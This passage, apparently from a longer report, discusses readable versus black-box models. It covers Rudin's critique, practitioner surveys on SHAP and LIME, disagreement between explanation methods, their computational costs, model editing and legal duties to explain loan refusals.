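Post-hoc tools can sometimes find faults of this kind too. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine on some images. She writes that a readable model would have revealed this, but so would "even an explainable model". High stakes are therefore a strong reason to require that experts can check a model, and a somewhat weaker reason to require that it be readable.

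### Secrecy and profit

Rudin thinks money is a large part of why courts and lenders keep buying black boxes when readable models are so often good enough. A company can charge courts for a licence to use COMPAS, but nobody would pay for three rules that anyone can copy. Companies that want to keep a formula secret may also have a reason to make it complex, because outsiders could easily work out a very short one from its results.

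She adds that the companies that profit from a black box don't suffer from its mistakes. A prisoner may spend years longer in prison because of a typing error, while the company that sold the score is unaffected. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality predictions from the company BreezoMeter. The predictions rated the air as good while other models showed dangerous pollution and people found ash on their cars. Because the model was secret, outsiders couldn't find out what had gone wrong.

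Companies sometimes defend secrecy by saying that people would manipulate a published model. Rudin replies that a good credit score should improve only when someone becomes more creditworthy, so a score that people can manipulate is badly designed. This argument is reasonable for credit, but less convincing for fraud detection, where criminals could use a published list of warning signs to avoid being caught.

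Profit from secrecy can't explain every black box, though. LightGBM and XGBoost are free, and anyone can inspect their code. The developers of TabAbax, a new pretrained model for tables, released it publicly. People use these models at least partly because they predict well, and some practitioners report losing accuracy with readable ones. Rudin also recognises reasons other than profit. Finding the best short rule list is computationally hard, and many organisations have no one trained to build a readable model.

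She suggests two rules for governments. The stricter one would bar organisations from using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Someone would have to decide what "equally well" means, which amounts to choosing ε for the Rashomon set. A lender whose black box was half a percentage point more accurate would say the ban didn't apply.

The milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. It would avoid most of the argument about thresholds and be useful whether or not Rudin is right about accuracy. A lender that wanted to use TabPFN-3 would also have to publish the results of, say, an explainable boosting machine. The lender would have an incentive to build a poor readable model, so the regulator would need to check that it had seriously tried to build a good one.

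## What practitioners use and how satisfied they are

Most of the people who have described their work in surveys and interviews run SHAP, LIME or a similar tool on an existing model, rather than building a model that people can read, as Rudin wants. Many of them don't think the results are good enough. Most of these studies are small and recruited people who already used explanation tools, so they are better evidence of what users experience than of how many users there are.

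### Which tools people use

The broadest figures come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. Of these firms, 75% were using AI, and 81% of those had some method of explaining their models. The most popular methods were feature importance (72%), which ranks a model's inputs by how much they matter overall, and SHAP (64%). More than half of the firms used three or more methods.

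These percentages are shares of firms, so a bank that used SHAP for one AI application would apparently count the same as a bank that used it for all of them. The large international banks had a median of 49 applications each. The firms were also answering their own regulators, which may have encouraged them to sound thorough.

The high figure for SHAP is still believable, because SHAP suits the models these firms use. Boosted decision trees made up 32% of all uses, and TreeSHAP can explain them quickly. Firms also used decision trees and linear models, but the survey doesn't show how often they treated a readable model as its own explanation. The shares for each tool may have changed since the survey. The share of firms using AI had risen from 58% to 75% in two years, and the Bank of England has since published a newer edition, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

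In interviews, people who explain NLP models named the same favourites. Dhaini and colleagues invited 94 people, 14 agreed, and a referral brought the total to 15. Nine or ten of them were practitioners (the paper gives both counts). Eight people named SHAP, seven named LIME, and six named a gradient-based method such as Integrated Gradients. According to the paper, everyone used SHAP, LIME or both, but the SHAP and LIME counts add up to 15, so it seems that nobody named both.

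Three people also mentioned other methods: attention scores, explainable word embeddings and decision trees. Only the model steward at the Canadian financial firm, a practitioner, reported using a transparent model. This person used decision trees as well as post-hoc tools.

In 2024 Habiba and colleagues published interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, who also often used SHAP and LIME. They used these tools mainly for their own understanding of models, and tended to prepare something more tailored for other audiences. The result is more convincing because two small studies found it, but Dhaini and colleagues only approached people with experience of explainability or interpretability. A team that had fitted a short decision tree to avoid needing such tools might not think it had that experience, and so would be missing from the sample.

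The questionnaire in *Position* reached some people of this kind. Its 43 respondents each described a recent project. Nine had used only readable models, and the other 34 had used post-hoc methods. Of those 34, 24 (71%) had used feature attribution, ten concept-based explanations, nine counterfactuals, eight explanations based on large language models and four mechanistic interpretability. Respondents could tick more than one method, and they ticked about two on average.

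Most respondents used feature attribution, but this is a broad category, and its users named 16 different techniques.

*Position* often calls its respondents practitioners, but 24 of the 34 worked in academia and only six in industry. The results are therefore mostly about academics who apply explanation methods, and they are weak evidence about data scientists in companies.

Both the interviews and the questionnaire may also understate the use of explanations written by language models. Dhaini and colleagues finished interviewing in September 2024, and most of the projects interviewees described were classification tasks, which suit SHAP and LIME well. Running these tools on a large language model takes so much memory and computing power that interviewees considered it infeasible. Dhaini and colleagues expect people to rely less on SHAP and LIME as they move to larger models.

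### Why they choose them

The 34 users of post-hoc methods could give more than one reason for choosing their particular method. Eighteen (53%) said that it was easy to implement or had good documentation, and 16 (47%) that it was popular. Ten (29%) said that rigorous research and testing supported it, and eight (24%) that it had a friendly interface for the end user.

Eight of the 34 said they hadn't known which method to use, and nine said it was unclear how to set the method's parameters. Nine is surprisingly few, given how much the neighbourhood width or the baseline can change an explanation. Some of the others may have known how to set these parameters, but some probably accepted the defaults without realising they had made a choice.

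The interviews also suggest that good software matters a lot. Some of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees complained that nobody maintained the packages for certain methods, which made those methods harder to apply. They wanted well-maintained libraries, support for tasks other than classification, and an open platform for explanation tools like Hugging Face, the website where developers share models.

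Interviewees also said that models explainable by design often perform worse. They minded this less when the stakes were low, because they could choose the model that performed best. In medicine and law they wanted both performance and explanations. Worse performance is the main stated reason for not following Rudin's advice, but the evidence here is people's impressions, not a measured comparison. The interviewees also worked with text, where Rudin's claim about accuracy is weakest.

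Senior managers also seem willing to trade transparency for performance. The research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 bank executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026, and 63% would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, according to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance*. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI software to banks, sponsored the research. Executives who would consider this trade might not make it, and they don't usually build or choose the models themselves. Based on this survey, though, a data scientist who proposed a readable but slightly less accurate model might have to persuade them to accept it.

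### Who sees the explanations

In an early study of deployed systems, published in 2020, Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at about 30 organisations. They found that most explanations went to machine-learning engineers, who used them to debug the model, and that few reached the people affected by its decisions. A year later, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed people working on AI projects at a large technology and consulting company, and found that who needed explanations, and what they needed from them, changed during a project. A tool chosen at the start, when developers are still looking for bugs, may therefore be a poor fit for the client who has to approve the finished system.

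More recent studies suggest a wider audience for explanations. In the questionnaire from *Position*, 21 of the 34 users of post-hoc methods meant their explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 17 for experts in another field, and 10 for people with no special expertise. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees talked mostly about winning the trust of users and clients. Both results are compatible with those of Bhatt and colleagues, because practitioners may want users to trust a system without ever showing them a SHAP chart.

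Even people who work on explanations don't need them in every project. Explainability was a main requirement in the work of seven of the 15 interviewees, an extra feature for five, and neither for three. It tended to be a requirement in areas such as finance, medicine and matching CVs to jobs. Only three of the 34 questionnaire respondents gave regulatory compliance as a goal, probably because so many respondents were academics, who seldom have to answer to a financial regulator.

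### Whether the tools are good enough

Eleven of the 15 people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. The questionnaire in *Position* gives a much more positive impression. Of the 34 users of post-hoc methods, 26 said the method had helped them significantly or moderately, and only one said it hadn't helped at all.

The two results are compatible because the questions were different. A developer might find that LIME helped her fix a sentiment classifier but still consider it inadequate for reassuring a client. *Position* also acknowledges that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to fill in a questionnaire about them.

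We can't infer much about practitioners in general from either number. Even if the 15 interviewees had been a random sample, 11 out of 15 would be consistent with a true dissatisfaction rate between about 45% and 92%. They weren't, since 80 of the 94 people invited never took part. Those who accepted could have been unusually frustrated or unusually happy with their tools.

Satisfaction is also an unreliable sign that a tool works. *Position* cites a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which practitioners were sometimes enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused. Some of the people who reported significant help may therefore have confidently fixed the wrong thing.

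The complaints are probably more informative than the ratings, because separate groups made the same ones. Of the 34 users of post-hoc methods, 15 didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, 15 found the results hard to understand or to explain to end users, and 13 had trouble fitting the method into their existing work. The interviewees also complained about the lack of accepted ways to evaluate explanations, and said that an explanation that made sense to them could be unclear to a client. One engineer had to interpret explanations of a model's decisions about medical texts without knowing any medicine. Others mentioned slow tools, unclear regulations, and poorer explanations for languages other than English.

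Some interviewees wanted datasets in which people have marked the reasons for each label, so that they could compare a tool's explanations with those reasons. But this would test only plausibility. If people had marked "not good" as the reason a review is negative, but the classifier had relied on the word "refund", a faithful explanation would highlight "refund" and get a low score.

Comparing explanations with expert knowledge, the most common check people already make, has the same weakness. When asked how they had evaluated whether their explanations were correct, 15 of the 34 said they had made this comparison, 13 had run sanity checks, 12 had used a quantitative metric and four had run a user study. Five hadn't checked but expected the explanations to be right because they matched their expectations. Three others hadn't checked and weren't sure.

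### People who used only readable models

Faithfulness should be less of a worry for the nine respondents who used no post-hoc methods. *Position* excludes them from its main results because questions about choosing and checking a post-hoc tool didn't apply to them. It reports their answers in an appendix.

| Answer | Users of post-hoc methods (34) | Users of readable models only (9) |
|---|---|---|
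| The method helped significantly | 15 (44%) | 7 (78%) |
| The method helped moderately | 11 (32%) | 2 (22%) |
| Chose it because rigorous research supports it | 10 (29%) | 6 (67%) |
| Meant the explanations for experts in another field | 17 (50%) | 7 (78%) |
| Didn't know how to check explanation quality | 15 (44%) | 3 (33%) |
| Found results hard to understand or explain to end users | 15 (44%) | 3 (33%) |
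| Lacked the computing resources or data | 10 (29%) | 0 |

All nine said the method had helped at least moderately. This is encouraging for Rudin's side, but nine people is a very small group. If the two groups were equally likely to answer "helped significantly", a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

The groups also differed in experience. Four of the nine people in the readable-models group had worked in machine learning for more than nine years and none for less than three, whereas about a quarter of the other group had less than three years' experience. Experienced people may get more out of any method. People also stay in the readable-models group only if a readable model is good enough for their problem. Someone who tried logistic regression on X-rays, gave up and trained a neural network would have been counted in the other group.

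The last few rows of the table show that three of the nine still found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users, and three didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. None had used a quantitative metric. *Position* takes this as a sign that they didn't need one, since the explanation of a readable model is faithful by construction.

Nine of the other 34 respondents had used readable models alongside post-hoc methods. In total, 18 of the 43 had used a readable model, far more than one would expect from the interviews.

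### When two tools disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. All of them used local post-hoc methods such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

Almost none of the 25 people worried about the size of the scores, and 24 said that scores from different methods aren't comparable. They worried when two methods picked different top features (21 people), gave the top features different signs (19), ranked them differently (18), or disagreed about which of two particular features mattered more (16). One person had seen an explanation in which bankruptcy counted towards denying a loan and another in which it counted against denying it. This person would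 trust the prediction given the first explanation but not the second.

Krishna and colleagues turned these worries into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) ÷ k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists, and sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign. In the earlier "not good" example, LIME with a width of 1 gave −0.76 for "not" and −0.26 for "good", while SHAP gave −0.45 and +0.05. With k = 2, feature agreement and rank agreement are both 1, because both tools list "not" first and "good" second. Sign agreement is ½, because the tools give "good" opposite signs.

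They then compared six post-hoc methods on real data. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in partly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words, but this measure is very strict. If one method ranks four words A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, C, D, A, the rank agreement is zero, although both chose the same words and mostly kept them in the same order.

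On photographs, agreement between explanation methods also depended on whether they scored patches of similar pixels or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored patches and shared 95% of their top ones. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored single pixels, and their rankings had almost no correlation (0.001).

Different tools and settings measure slightly different things, so their explanations can disagree without any tool being broken. The explanations disagreed even for logistic regression models, which people can read directly.

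Krishna and colleagues studied what people do when explanation tools disagree by showing 25 people pairs of explanations for predictions about defendants. Twelve worked in industry and 13 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. When participants thought two explanations disagreed, they could pick one to rely on or say that it depended. They picked Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it was available, and gradient multiplied by input only 7% of the time.

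Their reasons had little to do with the particular prediction being explained. In 33% of cases they preferred a method in general, for example because of its theory or its more recent paper. In 23% they said LIME or SHAP was better for tabular data. In another 32% they chose the explanation that matched their intuition, a habit Jacovi and Goldberg warn about.

Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed people either using arbitrary rules of thumb or not knowing how to resolve disagreements between explanations. The percentage is based on only the 14 participants who said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. It represents 12 people, some of whom may well have been academics. Seven of them had personal rules, such as choosing whichever method was easiest to implement. The other five had no solution, and one of these hoped that researchers would provide guidance.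 The remaining two participants suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful.

One proposed remedy is to train models on which the explanation tools agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds this agreement to the training objective and lets developers set its weight. Practitioners would see fewer conflicting explanations, but two tools can agree and both be misleading. The approach also changes the model to suit its explanations, so it loses one attraction of post-hoc methods, which is that they leave the model unchanged. The paper takes no position on whether the explanations are right, and treats them as one signal to use alongside other checks.

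### Whether researchers and practitioners differ

The only direct comparison of researchers and practitioners, by Dhaini and colleagues, found few differences. Both groups used the same main tools, had similar motives, and wanted explanations to be faithful. But practitioners used simpler and more consistent terms than researchers, who varied more in what they meant by "explainability".

Five or six researchers are too few to represent the field, and these may have been unusually close to practice. Three of them used existing explanation tools to study the detection of hate speech, depression and misinformation, much as a data scientist at a company would. People who design concept bottlenecks or rule lists might have given quite different answers.

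What researchers publish differs more clearly from what people use, including people who work at universities. The table compares the conference papers that *Position* analysed with its 34 users of post-hoc methods.

| Kind of explanation | Papers mainly about it | People who used it on a recent project |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 18% | 71% |
| Concept-based explanations | 31% | 29% |
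| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% | 12% |

Feature attribution is about four times as common among the users as in the papers. Some gap is expected, because most conference papers propose new methods. But most of these users were academics, so the gap can't be only a difference between universities and companies. Academics, too, apparently use the established tools when they need an explanation for their own projects.

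The gap is much smaller for readable models. About half of the conference papers claimed to study models that are interpretable by construction, which may be a looser category than readable models, and 18 of the 43 respondents (42%) had used a readable model.

In the same questionnaire, three of the nine respondents from industry had used only readable models, compared with five of the 29 from academia. These answers don't support the idea that companies avoid readable models. They even hint at the opposite, but three people are far too few to show that companies prefer them.

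## The practical argument for post-hoc tools

Many practitioners can't act on Rudin's argument because their model is already in use or came from a supplier. They have to explain the model they have, and post-hoc tools let them do that. The same tool works on many kinds of model, so they can replace the model later and keep their reports. They can also fit the explanation to its readers. Free software keeps the cost low, whereas designing a readable model takes expertise.

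All four claims are partly true. The claim about existing models is the strongest, and the claim about cost depends heavily on the model's size and how often people need explanations.

### Explaining a model that already exists

Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024) describe a typical case in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*. It comes from the carmaker BMW, which funded the study and employed two of the researchers. Customers sometimes ask BMW to pay part of a repair bill as a gesture of goodwill. A black-box model suggests how much of the labour and parts to cover, and human assessors decide. People at the company were reluctant to rely on a black box, so the researchers used Kernel SHAP to explain the suggestions without changing the model.

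Twenty-three people then answered a survey: 11 who use the suggestions, six who build the model, and six who check or oversee it. The median answer was "agree" on whether the explanation had increased their trust, whether they would follow the suggestion because of it, and whether it would help them finish faster. The explanations were also faithful and stable in a technical test. Haas and colleagues conclude that the three groups agree with one another, because a statistical test showed no difference between their answers. But two of the groups had only six people each, so the test could easily have missed a difference.

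The survey measured trust, not whether assessors made better decisions. Someone who follows a suggestion because it comes with an explanation will probably follow some bad suggestions too. Haas and colleagues recognise this risk and propose monitoring decisions for signs that assessors rely on the model too much or too little. They also think that taking part in the design made people more favourable to the system, so the explanations may not be the only reason people trusted it.

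BMW had a working model and staff who wanted reasons, so adding explanations was sensible. But this justifies explaining an existing black box, not building one. BMW developed its model in-house and could have tried a readable one at that stage. Haas and colleagues accept that readable models deserve consideration when developers think about explanations from the start.

An organisation that buys its model has less freedom to choose a readable one, and it may also have less access to the model it buys. Kernel SHAP needs thousands of runs of the model, and a supplier can limit or charge for them. The buyer has the best chance of getting a readable model, or at least enough queries to explain an opaque one, before it signs the contract.

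### Keeping the report when the model changes

A team that explains its boosted trees with SHAP can switch to a neural network and still give managers the same kind of chart. It doesn't have to retrain the people who read the charts or redesign the documents that contain them. This saves work, particularly for a bank with dozens of models of different kinds.

The saving is smaller when speed matters, because the fastest tools aren't model-agnostic. TreeSHAP works only on tree-based models, so the team that switched to a neural network would have to use a slower or less exact version of SHAP. Teams without access to a model's internals also have fewer methods to choose from. Calderon and Reichart sort explanation methods for text into seven families, and only three include methods that work without that access: feature attributions, counterfactuals and diagnostic sets.

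Charts with the same layout can also measure different things. In the earlier example, "not" scored −0.45 or −2.4 depending on which output SHAP explained. A manager comparing two such charts might think the new model had become much more sensitive to negation. The team therefore has to keep the settings constant as well as the layout, and some settings won't carry over to a different kind of model.

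Readable models can also be partly reused. A lender that updates its points system every year can keep the same one-page format and change only the points, but it loses this advantage if the problem becomes too complex for a points system. Model-agnostic tools are more useful when a team expects to try very different models, and they let the team compare a readable candidate with an opaque one using the same kind of explanation.

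### Fitting the explanation to its readers

The people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations tailored to each kind of user and to how much that user knows about the subject and the technology. Post-hoc tools suit this well because a developer can turn one set of SHAP scores into a chart for engineers and a few sentences for customers.

BMW staff chose between four presentations of the same kind of explanation. About half picked a text version that included some of the decision logic, twice the share expected from random choice. Among those who use the suggestions in their work, about 64% picked it. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the whole group runs from 31% to 69%, but the preference for text is fairly clear.

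The researchers hadn't expected this. They had also thought that staff would prefer rules, because the company already used a rule-based system, and that managers would want global explanations. Instead, people in all groups generally preferred to look at individual cases and liked feature importance. In an earlier survey that described the methods only in words, people had rated all of them useful and shown little preference. Haas and colleagues suspect that many hadn't understood the differences. People gave clearer answers when they saw concrete examples from their own work. So a team can't fit an explanation to its readers by guessing what they want, and asking them takes time.

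Presentation also changes what readers can learn. The text version ranks the factors but doesn't give the size of their effects, so an assessor can't see whether the top factor mattered ten times as much as the next or only slightly more. That omission may be acceptable in a format people will read, since anyone who needs the effect sizes can ask for the chart.

Changing an explanation's wording or layout is fairly harmless. But changing the baseline, the unit of input or the method can produce different explanations for the same prediction, and practitioners have no agreed rule for choosing between them.

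This freedom is dangerous when the person choosing the explanation has an interest in the result. BMW's researchers thought counterfactuals would appeal to dealers and customers, who could use them to get the largest possible contribution from the company, which has the opposite interest. A lender facing a complaint might prefer whichever baseline makes a refusal look most reasonable. An organisation can remove much of the temptation by fixing the settings before it looks at any individual case and then using them for everyone. This makes its explanations consistent, though it doesn't prove the settings were good.

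### What an explanation costs

Installing a SHAP package costs almost nothing, but running it can be expensive. Haas and colleagues measured Kernel SHAP separately for the two parts of each suggestion:

| Part of the suggestion | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to labour | 24.92 seconds | 9.99 GB |
| Contribution to parts | 24.15 seconds | 9.02 GB |

They ran the test on a machine with eight virtual processors and 28 GB of memory, using 3,000 samples per explanation. Their table lists these times as maximums, but their text describes 25 seconds as the average. Memory was the tightest constraint, so they capped it at about 10 GB, which let the system run on shared machines.

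Twenty-five seconds was acceptable because assessors didn't need the explanations immediately and the system could compute them in the background. Haas and colleagues warn that the same method could be a problem for systems that must respond in real time, such as a loan application on a website. At these speeds, one machine explaining both contributions in sequence would also need almost 14 hours for 1,000 requests.

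Large language models make the problem much worse, because every sample requires another run of the model. If a model took one second to classify a review, 3,000 runs in sequence would take 50 minutes. Running them in parallel would save time but not computation, and a customer who pays for each run would pay about 3,000 times as much for the explanation as for the prediction. This helps explain why Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees called their usual tools infeasible for such models. Integrated Gradients would take less computation, but companies that sell access to a model usually don't provide gradients.

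Long generated answers are also difficult to explain with SHAP, which needs a single number to divide among the inputs. When a model writes three paragraphs, someone has to choose whether that number is the probability of one word, a whole sentence, or the entire answer, and each choice gives different scores.

A small readable model needs almost no extra computation to explain a prediction, since its calculation is the explanation. The work comes earlier, when someone has to choose meaningful features and check that the result makes sense. For text and images, this can take a lot of expert work or may be impossible. For tables, the claim that readable models need special expertise is weaker than it used to be, because a developer can fit an explainable boosting machine with free software in much the same way as ordinary boosted trees.

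Good post-hoc explanations also need expert work. BMW's researchers ran two surveys, held focus groups and tested the method's faithfulness. A team that skips these steps will save money, but it won't know whether the explanations are accurate or whether anyone understands them. Ease of use is a good reason to try a tool first, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness, because the package is just as easy to install and its charts look just as neat when the scores are misleading.

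### Changing the explanation or changing the model

People who praise post-hoc tools for their flexibility usually mean that users can change the explanation. With a readable model, an expert can also change the model itself, which is more useful when the explanation reveals a mistake.

The logistic regression from earlier wrongly gave "not bad" a score of 0.07. An editor who notices this can add a weight of +3.4 for the pair. Together with the existing weights for "not" and "bad", the sum becomes

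−0.4 − 2.2 + 3.4 = +0.8

and the score rises to 0.69. Every text without that pair keeps exactly the score it had before, so the editor knows how far the change reaches.

If the original black-box classifier made the same mistake, LIME or SHAP might help a developer find it, but changing the explanation would not correct the score. The developer would have to either retrain the classifier with more examples of "not bad" and test whether this changed other predictions, or put a special rule in front of the classifier. Such a rule amounts to a small readable model for the cases the classifier gets wrong.

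Some software makes this kind of editing practical for text. *POTATO* (Kovács, Gémes and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool for building text classifiers from rules that people write and revise. The rules match patterns in a graph of how the words in each sentence relate to each other. For example, a rule could make a review negative if "not" modifies "good". In a typical grammatical graph, the two words stay linked when another word comes between them, so the rule would also cover "not very good", which a rule that looks only for adjacent words would miss.

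The tool suggests rules by ranking possible patterns, and immediately shows how well a rule performs on labelled examples. If a new rule wrongly matches "not only good but cheap", the editor can see the error in the results and narrow the rule. The tool can also recommend refinements, but the editor decides whether they make sense. Editing rules this way is slower than running SHAP on an existing classifier, but it produces a corrected classifier, which SHAP can't do.

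Additive models allow similar edits. Suppose a lender's model gives 10 points to people whose oldest account is 5 to 10 years old, but only 6 to those whose oldest account is 10 to 15 years old. A credit officer might discover that the dip comes from a group of bad loans the lender once bought, and raise the 6 to 12. Everyone in that range gains 6 points and nobody else's score changes. A SHAP chart might have revealed the dip in a black box, but the credit officer couldn't have removed it by hand.

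Edits can also do harm. The officer may be wrong about the cause of the dip, or the model may have balanced it with points for a correlated feature, so someone should test the edited model on new data. Corrections to a concept bottleneck are less predictable, since leaked information can make a correct edit worsen the prediction. An editable model can also become unreadable if people add rules without removing others. BMW's rule-based system was ten years old and had become so complex that Haas and colleagues doubt whether it still counts as interpretable. They think bad experiences with it explain why the staff didn't ask for rule-based explanations.

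### What the law requires of a lender

A lender that refuses an application may be legally required to explain the decision. In the European Union, the main duty currently comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted in the Dun & Bradstreet case (C-203/22) in February 2025. The company has to tell the customer which personal data it used in the automated assessment and how it used them. National law can't exclude this right as a general rule just because an answer would reveal a trade secret.

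The case concerned the company that calculated the score, not the phone operator that relied on it. When a lender buys scores, the supplier may therefore have to give an explanation too. The ruling doesn't favor one kind of model. But a small surrogate tree that gives the same result as the real scorer in 90% of cases would probably not count as a description of the procedure "actually applied".

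Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk don't apply until 2 December 2027. While the amendment was still a proposal, the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a set of slides for national governments, said that Article 86 might already apply but would have no practical effect yet, because no system would count as high-risk. The final law keeps the same structure, so this reasoning still seems to hold in December 2026.

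The amendment may also give lenders a reason to keep old models. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private lender that keeps an old black box might therefore stay outside Article 86 for years, while one that replaced it with a readable model in 2028 would come under the article. The GDPR applies to both lenders. Adding a post-hoc tool probably wouldn't count as a significant change in the scorer's design, though a court might disagree.

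In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, including the principal ones. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that the duty also applies to lenders whose algorithms are too complex for them to identify the reasons accurately.

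The bureau withdrew that circular and another on the same notices on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the circular only interpreted the law, though some may have read its withdrawal as permission to be vaguer. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also requires a notice when a lender bases a refusal on a credit report or on certain information from other third parties, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*.

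### One refusal, explained both ways

Consider a lender with a black-box scorer that estimates the probability of repayment and approves applicants who reach 0.70. One applicant gets 0.62. The lender compares her with a typical approved applicant, who gets 0.80, and finds that they differ in income and credit card balances. It then runs the scorer on every combination:

| Income | Card balances | Score |
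|---|---|---|
| Hers | Hers | 0.62 |
| Typical | Hers | 0.66 |
| Hers | Typical | 0.66 |
| Typical | Typical | 0.80 |

Shapley values divide the gap of 0.18 equally, with −0.09 for income and −0.09 for card balances. The lender can name both as specific reasons, which is roughly what American law requires. But if the letter includes the numbers, the applicant may conclude that paying off her cards would raise her score by 0.09, to 0.71, which is enough for approval. It would actually raise her score only to 0.66, and the lender would refuse her again.

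The lender can prevent this by running the scorer on the change it plans to suggest. The lender would then either tell her that she has to improve both her income and her card balances or find another change that works. The European court suggested giving this kind of information. A post-hoc explanation can serve her well, provided the lender checks its advice against the scorer rather than relying on the Shapley values alone.

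Now suppose the lender uses a points system instead, with a pass mark of 50. The applicant has 42 points. She received 12 points for card balances above 80% of her limit, and would have received 22 for balances below 30%. In its letter, the lender can tell her that reducing her balances to below 30% would raise her score to 52 and get her approved, if nothing else changed. She and a regulator can both check the sum, and the regulator could also check the rule for every other applicant without running the model thousands of times.

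A readable model still leaves the lender some choice about which reasons to give. The official interpretation of Regulation B, published by the CFPB, accepts more than one method for selecting them. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. For this applicant, the two comparisons disagree:

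| Factor | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 27 |
| Card balances | 12 | 22 | 15 |
| Age of oldest account | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 51 |

Her biggest shortfall is 10 points for card balances when she is compared with all applicants, but seven points for income when she is compared with those who just passed. The baseline problem from post-hoc attribution therefore remains even though the model is transparent. The lender can list both reasons when there are only three factors, but with 30, the choice of comparison could decide which reasons appear in the letter.

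The points system still has an important advantage. Both comparisons start from points the model used, so neither can omit an interaction or include a factor that played no part. The lender can also edit the points if the reasons turn out to be bad. It has to weigh these benefits against the cost of replacing a working scorer and any loss of accuracy, which could lead to more bad loans or more refusals of people who would have repaid.

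### Published guides to choosing a method

Several guides try to make this choice more systematic. Calderon and Reichart's table of the seven families lists the access each one needs and whether it explains single predictions or the whole model, so it can serve as a simple filter. A lender that bought a scorer and can't see its internals would be left with attributions, counterfactuals and diagnostic sets, and diagnostic sets wouldn't give it the reasons it needs for individual refusals. The table doesn't cover faithfulness, so the lender would still have to test for that in whichever method it picked.

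Haas and colleagues turned their work at BMW into a process that other companies can follow. A team identifies the groups who need explanations, asks what they want, chooses and tests a method, and then asks the same groups to judge the result. The process would help the lender decide how to word its letters. Haas and colleagues call it only rough guidance because suitable methods vary widely between fields. It also covers only post-hoc explanations.

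*Post-hoc vs ante-hoc explanations* (2024) is more useful to a team that hasn't yet built its model, since it covers both kinds. It offers a decision tree for choosing among six common methods, based on a literature survey and interviews with only five data scientists. A general guide also can't include the figure a lender most needs, which is how much accuracy a readable model would lose on the lender's own loans. To find that out, the lender has to train one and compare it with its existing scorer.
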